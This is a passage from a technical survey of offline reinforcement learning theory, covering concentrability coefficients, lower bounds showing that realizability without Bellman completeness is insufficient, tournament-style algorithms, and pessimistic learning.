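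loss ≤ ε/(1−γ) · max over s of d^{π*}(s)/d_ν^π(s) ≤ ε/(1−γ)² · max over s of d^{π*}(s)/ν(s).

The second inequality holds because the starting state alone contributes (1−γ)ν to d_ν^π. The numerator contains the optimal policy and no other.

To get this smaller coefficient, the learner must be able to run each intermediate policy, which is impossible with logged data alone. Munos and Szepesvári add that Kakade and Langford's theorem requires an unrestricted set of policies, and so applies only to finite problems. They also suspect that finding a starting distribution that closely matches how often a near-optimal policy visits each state may be as hard as finding a good policy. The conservative scheme needs many rounds because it changes the policy only slightly in each one. In a 2014 comparison of approximate policy iteration schemes, Scherrer concluded that it achieves a smaller mismatch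 coefficient but takes more iterations.

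## How large the coefficient must be: the question raised in 2019

The bounds in the previous section take C as given. Munos had computed it for a few small problems, but theorists had said little about which broader kinds of environment keep C small, or whether learning is possible when it isn't. Chen and Jiang raised both questions in 2019, about completeness as well as concentrability. For concentrability, they concluded that C depends on the environment as much as on the data, and that in some environments it is enormous no matter how carefully the data are collected.

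### A polynomial upper bound

Chen and Jiang begin with a simplified version of the earlier guarantees. The function class F is finite, and FQI uses the same n independent transitions in every round. If F is complete, then with probability at least 1−δ and after enough rounds, the loss is at most ε·V_max once n is of the order of

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

The formula comes from substituting a regression bound into the previous section's loss bound. With completeness, the mean squared residual of every round is at most on the order of V_max²·ln(|F|/δ)/n. The loss is at most the square root of that residual times 2√C/(1−γ)², and solving for n gives the formula.

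The number of transitions n is proportional to C, and halving ε quadruples n. The function class affects n only through the logarithm of its size, so squaring the number of functions at most doubles n. The horizon has the largest effect. With C = 10, a million functions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 170 million transitions, up to a constant factor. With γ = 0.99, it gives 10,000 times as many.

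The loss now shrinks as n^(−1/2), whereas Antos and colleagues and Munos and Szepesvári had obtained n^(−1/4) or slower. The improvement comes from a property of squared-error regression. When a candidate function's squared error in predicting the targets exceeds the correct function's by an average amount close to zero, the variance of that difference is also close to zero. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance to bound the mean squared residual by a multiple of 1/n instead of 1/√n.

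If completeness holds only approximately, the bound gains a term of 2√(C·b)/(1−γ)², where b is the inherent Bellman error. A large C can therefore make the bound useless even with unlimited data.

Chen and Jiang prove a similar bound for a variant of FQI that directly minimizes the estimated Bellman residual over F. This variant uses a second function class G, which must contain Tf for every f in F, and its bound has ln(|F||G|/δ) in place of ln(|F|/δ).

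### A tree that no data distribution covers

Leaving an important action out of the data makes C infinite. Chen and Jiang regard this failure as trivial and ask how large C must be under the most favorable data distribution.

Suppose the environment is a complete tree. The learner starts at the root, chooses among A actions at every node, and arrives at a leaf after H actions. Transitions are deterministic, and each sequence of actions leads to a different leaf, so there are A^H leaves. For every leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty. If no density ratio exceeds C, each leaf must therefore have a data probability of at least 1/C. Since the probabilities of the leaves add up to at most 1, A^H/C ≤ 1, and so

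C ≥ A^H.

With two actions and 20 steps, C is at least 1,048,576 for every data distribution, because sampling one leaf more often means sampling another less often.

Having many action sequences does not by itself make the coefficient large. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes an environment with one state and two actions, in which the data choose actions uniformly at random. As in the tree, there are 2^20 action sequences of length 20, but no density ratio exceeds 2. The number of sequences is a problem only for importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy. For a deterministic policy, this weight can reach 2^20. In the tree, covering the states is as hard as covering the episodes, because each node records the entire history.

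Randomness weakens the effect but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose each action in the binary tree leads to the intended branch with probability 0.9 and to the other branch otherwise. The best policy for reaching a given leaf then succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The data must give each leaf a probability of at least 0.9^20/C, and summing over the 2^20 leaves gives C ≥ 1.8^20, or about 127,000. This lower bound drops to 1 only when the success probability falls to one half, where actions have no influence.

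Covering a smaller set of policies can also reduce the coefficient. If the data mix the occupancy measures of 50 fixed policies in equal parts, none of their density ratios exceeds 50, because each policy supplies a fiftieth of the data. Li therefore treats coverability, the smallest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, as a property of both the environment and the policy class. But the guarantee for FQI requires the bound to hold for all policies, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*.

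### Why a better algorithm does not help

A large C makes the upper bound useless, but that alone does not rule out success by another algorithm. Chen and Jiang rule it out for the tree. They set its depth H to about 1/(1−γ), so that discounting reduces the rewards at the leaves only by a constant factor. One good leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, every other leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and all other rewards are 0. The position of the good leaf is unknown, so there are A^H possible environments.

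The learner gets a lot of help. It knows the tree and all its transitions, and it may choose the data distribution. Its class F contains the optimal Q-function of each possible environment, and G contains every function that the Bellman operator of any of these environments can produce from a function in F, so realizability and completeness both hold. The upper bound depends on the logarithms of the class sizes, which are also small. Here ln|F| is H·ln A and ln|G| is at most twice that. With two actions and 20 steps, ln|F| is about 14 and ln|G| is at most about 28.

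None of this reveals where the good leaf is. Any data distribution gives at least half of the leaves a probability of at most 2/A^H each. If the good leaf is one of them, n transitions contain on average at most 2n/A^H rewards from it. Distinguishing a probability of ½ + ε from ½ takes on the order of 1/ε² rewards, so n must be on the order of A^H/ε². For ε = 0.1 in the binary tree with 20 steps, that is around 100 million transitions. Data concentrated on the good leaf would be far more informative, but collecting them would require already knowing which leaf is good.

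Chen and Jiang's proof covers even active learners, which choose each action after seeing the earlier rewards. For them, the tree is equivalent to a slot-machine problem with A^H arms, one of which is slightly better. Known results for this problem give a lower bound on the order of A^H·ln(1/δ)/ε². Because the transitions are known and deterministic, an active learner could draw data from any fixed distribution and then run any offline algorithm on them. Every combination of data distribution and offline algorithm is therefore a special case of active learning, so the same lower bound applies.

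So no algorithm can have a guarantee that holds for all environments and is polynomial in A, 1/(1−γ), ln|F|, ln|G|, 1/ε and 1/δ. This does not contradict the upper bound, because C is exponential in H here. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, later proved an exponential lower bound for value functions that are linear in known features, which holds even when the data come from the best distribution that can be chosen in advance.

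However, a large C does not make every problem hard. Suppose the reward at a leaf of the binary tree depends only on how many times the learner went right. Nodes at the same depth with the same number of right turns are interchangeable, since they have the same rewards and lead to equivalent nodes. A tree with 20 steps has only 441 combinations of group and action, counting each group of leaves once and every other group once per action. If F consists of all functions that are constant on these groups, it is complete and its Bellman residuals are also constant on the groups, so the change of measure has to compare only the probabilities of groups. With data spread evenly over the 441 combinations, a factor of 441 replaces the million, even if most leaves never appear in the data. Chen and Jiang sketch this relaxation in an appendix. Their proof for FQI needs the inequality only for functions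 of the form f − Tf′, with f and f′ in F. To use the relaxation here, though, the learner must know the groups.

### Environments in which good data exist

If there are X states and A actions, a uniform data distribution gives each state-action pair probability 1/(XA). No policy visits a pair with probability greater than 1, so C ≤ XA. This bound is small enough to be useful for a board with 50 positions, but not for camera images, because there are too many possible images.

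Images often come from a much simpler process. In a video game or a simulated maze, a small number of hidden states may determine what happens next, while the learner sees a picture generated at random from the current one. Suppose there are Z hidden states and A actions, and each picture can come from only one hidden state. Suppose also that each data point is generated by drawing a hidden state uniformly, then a picture x from that state, and an action uniformly. If q(x) is the probability of x given its hidden state, x appears in the data with each action with probability q(x)/(ZA). Any policy reaches x with probability at most q(x), because it must first be in the right hidden state. Hence C ≤ ZA. For a maze with 100 cells and four actions, C is at most 400, however many pictures there are.

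Xie and colleagues extend this to pictures that also contain irrelevant events, such as passing traffic, which may follow complicated patterns of their own. If actions cannot affect these events, the number of their possible states does not affect the bound. A policy could react to the traffic and so correlate the learner's position with it, but it cannot make any traffic state more common. The bound C ≤ ZA, where Z counts only the relevant hidden states, therefore still holds for data in which the traffic has its natural distribution at each step and the relevant hidden state and the action are uniform and independent of the traffic.

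In low-rank environments, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)ψ_d(s′).

After any transition, the distribution of the next state is then a combination of the same d functions ψ₁, …, ψ_d, and only the d weights depend on the policy. We can choose a set of at most d policies whose state distributions span the largest possible volume in this d-dimensional space. The state distribution of any other policy is a combination of the chosen ones, with coefficients between −1 and 1. If a coefficient were larger than 1 in absolute value, replacing the corresponding policy with the new one would increase the volume, which is already the largest possible.

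Let μ be the average of the chosen state distributions, combined with uniformly random actions. The probability that a new policy visits a state is at most the sum of that state's probabilities under the chosen distributions, which is at most d times their average. The random actions add a factor of A, so C ≤ dA, regardless of the number of states. With d = 10 and four actions, C is at most 40. The tree does not qualify as low-rank, because its A^H leaves require a rank of at least A^H.

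Chen and Jiang prove the case of hidden states in this way and note that the argument carries over to low-rank transitions. The argument produces a data distribution that is a mixture of distributions generated by policies. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) gives an explicit alternative that requires knowing the functions ψ. In this alternative, each state's probability is proportional to the length of the vector ψ(s), and actions are chosen uniformly. If the vectors φ(s,a) have length at most 1 and the lengths of the ψ(s) sum to at most B, then C ≤ BA.

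According to *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020), low rank was then the only general structure known to make concentrability possible. The result on irrelevant events also covers problems without low rank, because the rank can grow with the number of traffic states while the bound on C stays the same.

### The connection to Bellman rank

The same structures had already appeared in the theory of exploration. In 2017, Jiang and colleagues introduced Bellman rank to describe environments that a learner can explore efficiently. Each time step has a matrix with one row for each policy and one column for each function f in F. An entry is the average Bellman residual of f over the states that the policy reaches at that step, when the next action is greedy for f. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these matrices.

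A policy affects its row only through its state distribution. If all the state distributions lie in a d-dimensional space, so do the rows, and the Bellman rank is at most d. The same low dimension makes C ≤ dA possible, which is why Chen and Jiang called Bellman rank the counterpart, in online exploration, of the concentrability coefficient.

The correspondence is incomplete because Bellman rank depends on the function class and C does not. In the tree whose rewards depend only on the number of right turns, states at the same depth with the same number of right turns form a group, and there are at most 21 groups at any depth. The Bellman rank is therefore at most 21 for functions that take the same values at every state in a group, but C is more than a million. Chen and Jiang saw this difference as a reason to include the function class in the definition of C.

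Xie and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. They construct a two-step problem with two actions and many irrelevant states, for which some data distribution keeps C below a constant. The Bellman–Eluder dimension, a related measure that is small whenever the Bellman rank is small, grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant states. Concentrability controls squared residuals, which cannot cancel. The Bellman rank and the Bellman–Eluder dimension instead use average residuals, in which positive and negative errors can cancel, so a function may look accurate under many policies and still be badly wrong under the next one.

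### Collecting the data

A large C requires more samples. Even when a small C is achievable, someone still has to collect suitable data, because the bounds above show only that a good distribution exists. Jiang and Xie call covering all policies a heavy burden on the data because the data must be very exploratory. In medicine, it would mean giving patients treatments that their doctors consider inferior, often enough to learn the effects.

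Even when the environment permits good coverage, choosing actions at random may not provide it. A combination lock with 20 steps is an example. At each step, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other leads to a dead end. There are 22 states and two actions, so uniform data would give C ≤ 44. But a policy that chooses actions at random reaches the final state with probability 2^(−20), while the correct policy always reaches it. For data from the random policy, C is therefore at least 1,048,576, as in the tree.

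A learner that can interact with the environment may be able to build better data step by step. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) does this for low-rank environments. Suppose the learner already has a mixture of policies that covers the states at one step with coefficient d. Taking random actions from those states gives data that cover the states at the next step with coefficient dA. The learner uses these data to estimate every policy's distribution over next states, then selects d policies by the volume argument. The mixture of these policies brings the coefficient back to d. Without this selection, the coefficient would grow by another factor of A at each step. A learner with only a fixed data set cannot do this and has to rely on the coverage the data already provide (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

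### Checking the coefficient

C is hard to determine even with a data set. The frequencies in the data estimate μ, at least for pairs that occur often. But the numerator of the density ratio is the occupancy measure, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and C requires the numerator's largest value over all policies. Jiang and Xie note that the coefficient is generally inaccessible even for a single given policy. If the policy of interest is the optimal one, the learner does not know the policy either.

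Decisions with only one step are an exception. A policy then does not affect which states occur, so C is one divided by the smallest probability of any action in any state under the policy that collected the data. Hospitals or websites that randomize their decisions can record these probabilities.

With several steps, action probabilities still give an upper bound on C. Suppose one policy collected all the data and chose every action with probability at least p in every state. Any other policy is then at most (1/p)^H times as likely as this one to take a given sequence of H actions, so C ≤ (1/p)^H if each step has its own data distribution. Computing this bound doesn't require knowing the transitions. With two equally likely actions and 20 steps, however, the bound is again 1,048,576, even if the true coefficient is 2, as in the environment with one state.

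If there are few states, one can instead bound the coefficient by one divided by the smallest data probability of any state-action pair, but this bound is always at least the number of pairs. It also requires a reliable estimate for the rarest pair. In 10,000 random attempts at the combination lock, the chance of seeing the final state even once is about 1%, so a learner usually cannot tell from such data whether any policy reaches that state.

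Showing that C is large is easier. Suppose the logging policy visits a state at step 5 in 30% of episodes and chooses one action there once in a thousand visits. A policy that follows the logging policy up to that point and then always takes the rare action has a density ratio of 1,000 for that state and action. With enough episodes, we can estimate this ratio from the data without assuming anything about what happens after the action.

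Linear function classes allow a more informative check. Let φ(s,a) be a known vector of features with length at most L, and let F consist of linear functions of φ. Under completeness, every Bellman residual is also linear, so it equals u·φ(s,a) for some vector u. Its mean square is at most L²·|u|² under any policy and at least σ·|u|² under the data distribution, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data. The ratio L²/σ can therefore replace C in the change of measure for every policy, and the learner can estimate σ from the recorded pairs alone. The check still depends on completeness, which involves the unknown transitions. If each state-action pair has its own feature, σ is the smallest data probability, so L²/σ is again at least as large as the number of pairs.

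## Whether covering all policies makes realizability enough, 2019 to 2026

The guarantee for FQI requires both a small C and Bellman completeness, which means that the function class F contains Tf for every f in F. Completeness can fail when the learner enlarges F. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that, even under uniform concentrability, realizability (the assumption that F contains Q*) is not enough without completeness.

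Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm relying only on realizability and a bounded C can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a number of transitions polynomial in C, ln|F|, 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε. Every known analysis based on C needed a stronger assumption about F, but they saw no way to prove the conjecture with existing techniques. Their tree with A^H leaves does not prove the conjecture, because its C is exponentially large.

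### What completeness does for the learner

Q* is the only function whose Bellman residual is zero everywhere. It therefore seems natural to choose the function in F with the smallest mean squared residual on the data. However, each transition contains only one next state. The squared difference between f(s,a) and the target r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′,a′) has the average

E_μ[(f − Tf)²] + the average variance of the target given s and a.

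The variance depends on f, so minimizing this sum favors functions whose values vary little between possible next states. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, after which the episode ends. Without discounting, the correct values of the first, good and bad states are 0.5, 1 and 0. If the data contain the three states equally often, the correct function has an average squared difference of 0.083, all of it variance. A function with the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 is wrong at two states, but its average is only 0.0625. Minimizing the sum would select this function however much data there was.

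A simulator could remove the variance by drawing two independent next states for each pair. Without one, the learner can fit a second function g in F to the same targets and subtract its squared error. The variance cancels, which leaves

E_μ[(f − Tf)²] − min over g in F of E_μ[(g − Tf)²].

Under completeness, the subtracted term is zero. Without completeness, a bad f can score zero, because f scores zero whenever no function in F is closer to Tf than f is.

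Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They note that realizability and a bounded C suffice when transitions are deterministic, because there is no variance to remove, so a proof had to use random transitions. Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade had shown in 2020 that realizability is not enough for linear functions, but they assumed only feature coverage, a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, which is weaker than a bound on density ratios.

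### A tournament between candidate functions

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) showed that realizability is enough under a stronger form of coverage. Its algorithm, the Batch Value-Function Tournament, divides the state-action pairs into groups and uses functions that are constant on each group. Fitting such a function by least squares averages the targets in each group. Applying T and then averaging is the same as applying the Bellman operator of a modified environment, in which every pair has the average reward and the average transition probabilities of its group. This operator is a contraction, so it leaves exactly one function unchanged. If Q* is constant on each group, that function is Q*, because averaging does not change TQ* = Q*.

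A general class F is not piecewise constant, so the learner rounds the functions' values to a grid and groups the state-action pairs on which the rounded functions are constant. The tournament compares only two functions at a time because grouping by every function in F at once would create far too many groups. With 100 grid values, two functions produce at most 10,000 groups, while ten could produce 10^20.

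For each f and each opponent f′, the algorithm forms the groups on which the rounded versions of f and f′ are both constant. It applies the estimated operator for these groups to f and measures the root-mean-square distance between the result and f over the data. The score of f is the largest such distance over all opponents, and the algorithm returns the greedy policy of the function with the lowest score. Q* scores close to zero because it is nearly constant on the groups in all its comparisons. Every other function is compared with Q*, and the operator for those groups leaves only Q* unchanged. A comparison between two wrong functions may be meaningless, but it can only raise their scores.

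To bring the loss down to ε·V_max, the tournament needs on the order of

C²·ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where C now stands for the stronger coefficient defined below. One factor of 1/ε² is the usual statistical cost and the other comes from the number of groups. With C = 10, a million functions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^15, ten million times the corresponding figure for FQI. The algorithm would also have to make 10^12 comparisons. It is more practical for choosing among a few functions that other algorithms have already produced, where the only requirement on the class is that one candidate be close to Q*.

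### Coverage of transitions that no policy makes

The tournament needs constants C_S and C_A such that

P(s′|s,a) ≤ C_S·μ(s′) for all s, a and s′, and μ(a|s) ≥ 1/C_A for all s and a.

The starting distribution must also be at most C_S·μ, and the coefficient in the sample bound is C_S·C_A. The condition on P is Munos's one-step condition from 2003, which later authors call pushforward concentrability. Unlike a bound on the uniform coefficient, it also applies to transitions out of states that no policy reaches. The proof needs this because grouping mixes transitions, so a reachable pair in the modified environment can inherit the transitions of an unreachable pair in its group.

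A simplified version of Xie and Jiang's counterexample shows how the uniform and pushforward coefficients differ. At the start, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 1.9, and both end the episode. No policy reaches state u, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state v, which gives no reward and ends the episode. A quarter of the data are "left" transitions, a quarter are "right" transitions, and half start in u. The uniform coefficient is 4, and v doesn't affect it because no policy reaches v. The pushforward coefficient is infinite because u always leads to v and μ(v) = 0.

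Now let F contain Q* and one wrong function, with γ = 0.9:

| | Left | Right | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong function | 7 | 1.9 | 7 | 10 |

Each function gives "left" and u the same value, so the tournament groups them. For the wrong function, the target is 1 at "left" and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 at u. There are twice as many transitions from u, so the average target is 7, which is what the function predicts. Both functions score zero, and a learner using the wrong one would choose "left". Deleting the data from u would solve the problem, but in general the learner does not know which states are unreachable.

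FQI also fails on the same example if it uses these groups. Not every algorithm fails, because the "left" transitions alone show a reward of 1 where the wrong function predicts 7. To prove the conjecture, one has to hide the error from every algorithm.

### The proof of the conjecture

Foster and colleagues hide it with random transitions and many states. Their environments have a start state, S − 5 intermediate states, and four final states W, X, Y and Z, where the process stays forever. From the start state, a safe action leads to W, and a risky action leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the intermediate states, called the planted states. Planted states lead to X or Y. The other intermediate states, called unplanted, lead to Z or Y, but no policy can reach them. Actions have no effect after the first step. The reward per step is 1 in X, 0 in Y and 3γ/8 in W. The other quantities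 depend on which of two families the environment belongs to.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | safe | risky |

With γ = 0.9, the safe action is worth about 3.0 in both families, while the risky action is worth about 2.0 in the first and 4.1 in the second. The reward in Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so within each family Q* is the same whichever states are planted. A class F with two functions, f₁ and f₂, therefore satisfies realizability for all the environments. F also contains the Q-function of every policy, since later actions do not matter.

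One eighth of the data come from the start state, half from the intermediate states, and three eighths from W, X and Y, with actions chosen at random. The data contain no transitions from Z, which no policy can reach. A policy can take a given action at the start state with probability 1, while that state-action pair has probability 1/16 in the data, so the density ratio there is 16. The ratios at the planted states and at W, X and Y are also at most 16. Hence C = 16, regardless of the number of states.

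To choose the right action, the learner must find out how likely a planted state is to lead to X. The rewards in the data do not help, because each of W, X and Y gives the same reward in both families and the reward in Z never appears. The overall frequencies of the next states do not help either, because in both families a randomly chosen intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Y with probability 1/2 and to Z with probability 3/8. The learner also cannot use F to tell which states are planted, because f₁ and f₂ are each constant across the intermediate states.

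Seeing the same intermediate state twice would help distinguish the two families. If the risky action leads to a state in one transition, that state must be planted, and a second transition starting there is evidence about the probability of reaching X. Such repetitions are rare when there are far more states than transitions. Without them, the data have almost the same distribution in both families when averaged over all possible choices of planted states.

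The theorem holds for every S ≥ 9 and every γ between ½ and 1. Any algorithm that uses fewer than c·S^(1/3) transitions has an expected loss of at least c′/(1−γ) in some environment, where c and c′ are fixed constants. The proof covers samples of up to ∛(S−5)/20 transitions. A million transitions are therefore too few once there are about 8 × 10^21 states, which is fewer than the number of possible black-and-white images with 73 pixels. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss is then at least 0.25, compared with about 0.5 for choosing between the two actions by coin toss.

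This proves the conjecture, since C, |F| and the horizon stay fixed while S grows. A version with only three steps also works. If the learner could act in the environment, it could try the risky action repeatedly, and the number of attempts needed would not depend on S. The problem would also be easy if the data contained no unplanted states. Foster and colleagues call this obstacle over-coverage, because the extra data hide the information that the learner needs.

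A complete class would contain a function that identifies the planted states, because applying T to f₁ in an environment from family 2 gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones. Each choice of planted states produces a different function, and a class that is complete for every environment must contain all of them. With 100 intermediate states, a quarter of them planted, that is about 2.4 × 10^23 functions. In general, ln|F| would have to grow in proportion to S, so the bound for FQI would also depend on the number of states.

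### When the data come from actual policies

No policy could have collected these data, because they contain transitions from unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data drawn from a mixture of distributions that policies generate at particular time steps. For every C ≥ 64, any algorithm that uses fewer than

c · min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))}

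transitions has an expected loss of at least a constant in some environment. F again contains only two functions and includes the Q-function of every policy.

The intermediate states now form several layers, and the risky action leads to deeper layers with exponentially decreasing probability. Planted states still lead to X or Y, but unplanted states lead to planted states of the next layer. Only the last layer leads to Z. Every state is now reachable, but policies reach Z so rarely that the data can almost omit it while C remains bounded. Without knowing the reward in Z, the learner cannot determine the value of the last layer, so it cannot determine the value of the layer before it, and so on back to the start.

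This result is weaker when the coefficient C is small. The term 2^(C/32) is only 4 at C = 64 and reaches a million at about C = 640. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm whose sample size is exponential in C but independent of S.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out another limitation, which is that the data in the second theorem come only from the first two time steps. That is enough to keep the coefficient bounded in the discounted setting. In a finite-horizon problem, the data must cover each step separately, so they contain information about what happens later. Real data sets also usually contain whole trajectories, and Foster and colleagues had left open whether these would help.

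### Merging states that have the same values

Jia and colleagues answer both questions for policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of a given policy π. Here the Bellman operator T^π uses π's next action instead of the best one, and realizability means that F contains Q^π.

The learner has no reason to distinguish two states if every function in F takes the same values at both and most states appear at most once in the data. Jia and colleagues therefore merge such states into groups and average the transition probabilities between groups over the data, using π's actions. They then run π in this merged model. The aggregated concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of a collection of groups in the merged model and the probability that the data contain those groups with π's action. The maximum excludes collections that π visits with probability below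 ε, since they hardly affect the estimate.

For any merged model with coefficient C̄, Jia and colleagues construct evaluation problems that require on the order of C̄/ε transitions, up to logarithmic factors. A version of the tournament needs at most on the order of C̄·H⁶·ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ transitions. Both bounds increase with C̄, but they depend differently on H and ε. C̄ is never larger than the pushforward coefficient, and it can be much smaller than the ordinary coefficient if all states belong to one group.

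It can also be exponentially larger, even when one policy collected the data. Suppose each step has three states. The evaluated policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. The logging policy takes the evaluated policy's action with probability only 1/H². Its usual action leaves the process in state 1 or 2 with probability ½ and otherwise moves it to state 3. The process starts in state 3 with probability ½ and in state 1 with nearly all the remaining probability. From the third step on, the evaluated policy is always in state 3, which makes up at least half of the data, and C is at most of order H³.

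If states 1 and 2 form one group, most of the group's data come from state 1, from which the evaluated policy stays in the group for one more step. In the merged model, the policy therefore leaves the group with a probability of only about 1/H at each step. With H = 20, the policy is still in the group at step 20 with a probability of at least 2.7% in the merged model, although it actually left long before. Under the data distribution, the group's probability at that step is about one in a million. C̄ thus grows exponentially in H, and so does the number of transitions that any algorithm needs on the corresponding evaluation problems, even though F has only two functions.

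A learner could identify the problem from whole trajectories, because the state two steps later depends on whether the process was in state 1 or 2. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert many copies of each step. In a copy, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The logging policy chooses between them with equal probability, so with K copies, the chance that no replacement occurs is 2^(−(K−1)). A replacement makes the state independent of the earlier part of the trajectory. The construction at most doubles C. Evaluation still requires a number of trajectories exponential in the original horizon H. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to choosing a policy.

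### Conditions that can replace completeness

These lower bounds apply to the worst case, and several positive results lie between them and completeness. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures how incomplete a class is by

β = sup over f in F of [min over g in F of ‖g − T^π f‖_μ] / ‖f − T^π f‖_μ,

where ‖·‖_μ is the root mean square over the data. Under completeness β is 0, and it never exceeds 1, because g = f is always a possible choice. Subtracting the best fit from the squared error of f then leaves at least (1−β²) times the mean squared residual of f. If β < 1, a small score therefore still implies a small residual. When F contains Q^π, the error in the estimated value is at most on the order of

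1/(1−γ) · 1/(1−β) · √(C·ln(|F|/δ)/n),

where C compares residuals under π with residuals on the data. Earlier bounds added a term for the inherent Bellman error. Here incompleteness only increases the amount of data needed, by a factor of 1/(1−β)². This factor is about 11 for β = 0.7 and 10,000 for β = 0.99. FQI for policy evaluation inherits the bound if it converges, which the assumptions do not guarantee.

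The hard family of Foster and colleagues has β = 1. In an environment from family 1, applying T^π to the wrong function f₂ gives values that are too low at the planted states and too high at the unplanted ones by the same amount. f₂ is the function in F that best fits these values.

Another approach estimates the density ratio w between the policy and the data and uses it to reweight the recorded rewards. This requires a second function class that contains w or a good approximation. Foster and colleagues note that this class can have to be large for the hard family. For a policy that takes the risky action, w is positive at planted states and zero at unplanted ones, so without prior knowledge the class needs a function for every possible set of planted states.

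van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, use density ratios to change the regression instead. Suppose π has a stationary distribution, one that stays the same after each step under π. If g is the difference between two functions, T^π turns it into γ times the average of g at the next pair. Averaging cannot increase the mean square, and under the stationary distribution the next pair is distributed like the current one. T^π therefore shrinks root-mean-square distances by a factor of γ. Least-squares fitting in a convex class does not increase these distances, provided it uses the same weights. The proposed algorithm accordingly weights each squared error by the ratio of the stationary distribution to μ.

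Weighted fitted evaluation replaces completeness with three assumptions: a convex function class, data that cover the stationary distribution of π, and accurate weights. Errors in the weights matter less when the class is nearly complete. In experiments with 100-state random environments and a linear class that contained Q^π but was not complete, ordinary fitted evaluation diverged for γ above about 0.92. The weighted version converged for every γ tested, up to 0.99, though its error was sometimes slightly higher at moderate values of γ. The experiments used exact weights, but a learner would have to estimate them, typically with a harder optimization method.

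The guarantee also concerns the average error over the pairs that π visits in the long run, which may not include the starting state. In the hard family, every stationary distribution puts all its probability on the final states, so a small average error there does not show which first action is better.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) connects several of these coefficients for linear functions. Suppose Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ for known features φ and an unknown vector θ. The standard algorithm, LSTDQ, chooses θ so that the difference φ(s,a)·θ − r − γφ(s′,a′)·θ, with a′ drawn from π, averages to zero over the data when multiplied by each feature. This gives the linear system Aθ = b.

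Let B be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones on the data, and let φ₀ be the average feature vector at the start under π. Applying B repeatedly to φ₀ gives a predicted path of the features, with the discounted average

m = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t B^t φ₀, with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the sum converges, the feature-dynamics coverage is C_φ = mᵀΣ⁻¹m, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The error in the estimated value is at most on the order of V_max/(1−γ) · √(C_φ·ln(1/δ)/n), plus terms that shrink faster as n grows.

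With a single feature and φ₀² = Σ, the coefficient is ((1−γ)/(1−γB))². For γ = 0.9, it is 1 when B = 1, about 3.3 when B = 1.05, and 100 when B = 1.1. Coverage worsens quickly as B, the predicted growth of the feature, approaches 1/γ, even if the true features stay bounded.

If each state-action pair has its own feature, C_φ equals the mean square of the density ratio, E_μ[w²]. With one feature for each combination of group and action, C_φ is the mean-square version of aggregated concentrability. When completeness holds, B predicts the average next features exactly, and C_φ reduces to the usual coefficient for linear functions, which depends on the features that π visits in the real environment.

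Amortila and colleagues assume that realizability holds and that A and Σ are invertible. In the hard family, A is not invertible. With f₁ and f₂ as the two features, both functions satisfy the equations exactly, because their errors at planted and unplanted states cancel. LSTDQ therefore cannot identify the correct one, even with unlimited data.

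## Covering one policy instead of all, 2020 to 2026

Realizability is not enough, even when the data cover every policy. A different line of work, which began around 2020, keeps strong assumptions about the function class but replaces uniform concentrability with coverage of a single good policy. With such data, the learner must be pessimistic, which means choosing the policy with the highest estimated lower bound on its value.

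### Why an ordinary learner needs wide coverage

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has one state, one step and two actions. The actions have average rewards of 1 and 0, and each recorded reward includes standard normal noise. Of N recorded rewards, all but one come from the better action. In this setting, FQI averages the rewards of each action and picks the one with the higher average. The single reward from the worse action exceeds 1 with probability about 0.16, and the learner then usually chooses that action. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2, so more data of this kind does not help.

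With N = 1,000, the better action makes up 99.9% of the data. The density ratio is about 1.001 for the better action and 1,000 for the worse one. The learner fails because it overestimates the worse action, which an optimal policy never takes.

A lower confidence bound repairs this. For each action a with N_a recorded rewards, the learner subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

b(a) = √(2·ln(4A/δ)/N_a), where A is the number of actions.

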